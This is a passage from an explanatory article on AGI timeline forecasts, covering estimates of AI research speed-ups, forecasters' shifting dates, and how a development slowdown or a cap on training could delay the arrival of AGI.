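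Several estimates of AI's effect on research also look too low now, at least for Anthropic. In the spring, Todd accepted a labour uplift of about 1.6 and a progress speed-up of about 1.2. He thought an intelligence explosion would come in three to four years if trends continued, and in one to two if they accelerated. Another forecaster wrote early in the year that research would go about twice as fast once models had six-month time horizons, perhaps in early 2028. METR found roughly that speed-up in October 2026, when the longest measured horizons were a few days at most.

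Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress for 18 months may still overestimate it next time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988, based on compute, that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and settled on the late 2020s, which could still prove right.

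### If people slow it down

All the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group explicitly adopted this condition only in August, after finding that some of its forecasters had been assuming it while its written materials suggested the opposite, so its older dates are not strictly comparable with the new ones. Mowshowitz notes that companies or governments could still act together to slow development, which would move the dates later. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

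How much a limit on AI development would delay the changeover depends on what the limit covers and what AI still lacks. A one-year halt to all research and training would delay every date by about a year. A freeze on the size of training runs would still allow progress through more efficient methods. Under the assumptions in the first table, it would add about ten months to the 16-month wait and almost two and a half years to the four-year one, as long as efficiency kept improving sixfold a year. Efficiency might improve faster than that, because companies could use the spare chips for experiments. If AI still needs a new idea, the freeze might hardly delay its discovery.

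Pachocki proposes limiting pretraining loss, so that developers could not get around the limit with a more efficient method. He doubts that work on aligning and monitoring AI will move fast enough for developers to use the full speed-up in pretraining safely. Nesov thinks a lasting ban becomes more likely if AGI has not arrived by some point between 2035 and 2045, because public attitudes will have had time to change. A higher chance of a ban would lower the probability of late dates in every forecast, including those of people who expect the research itself to take decades.
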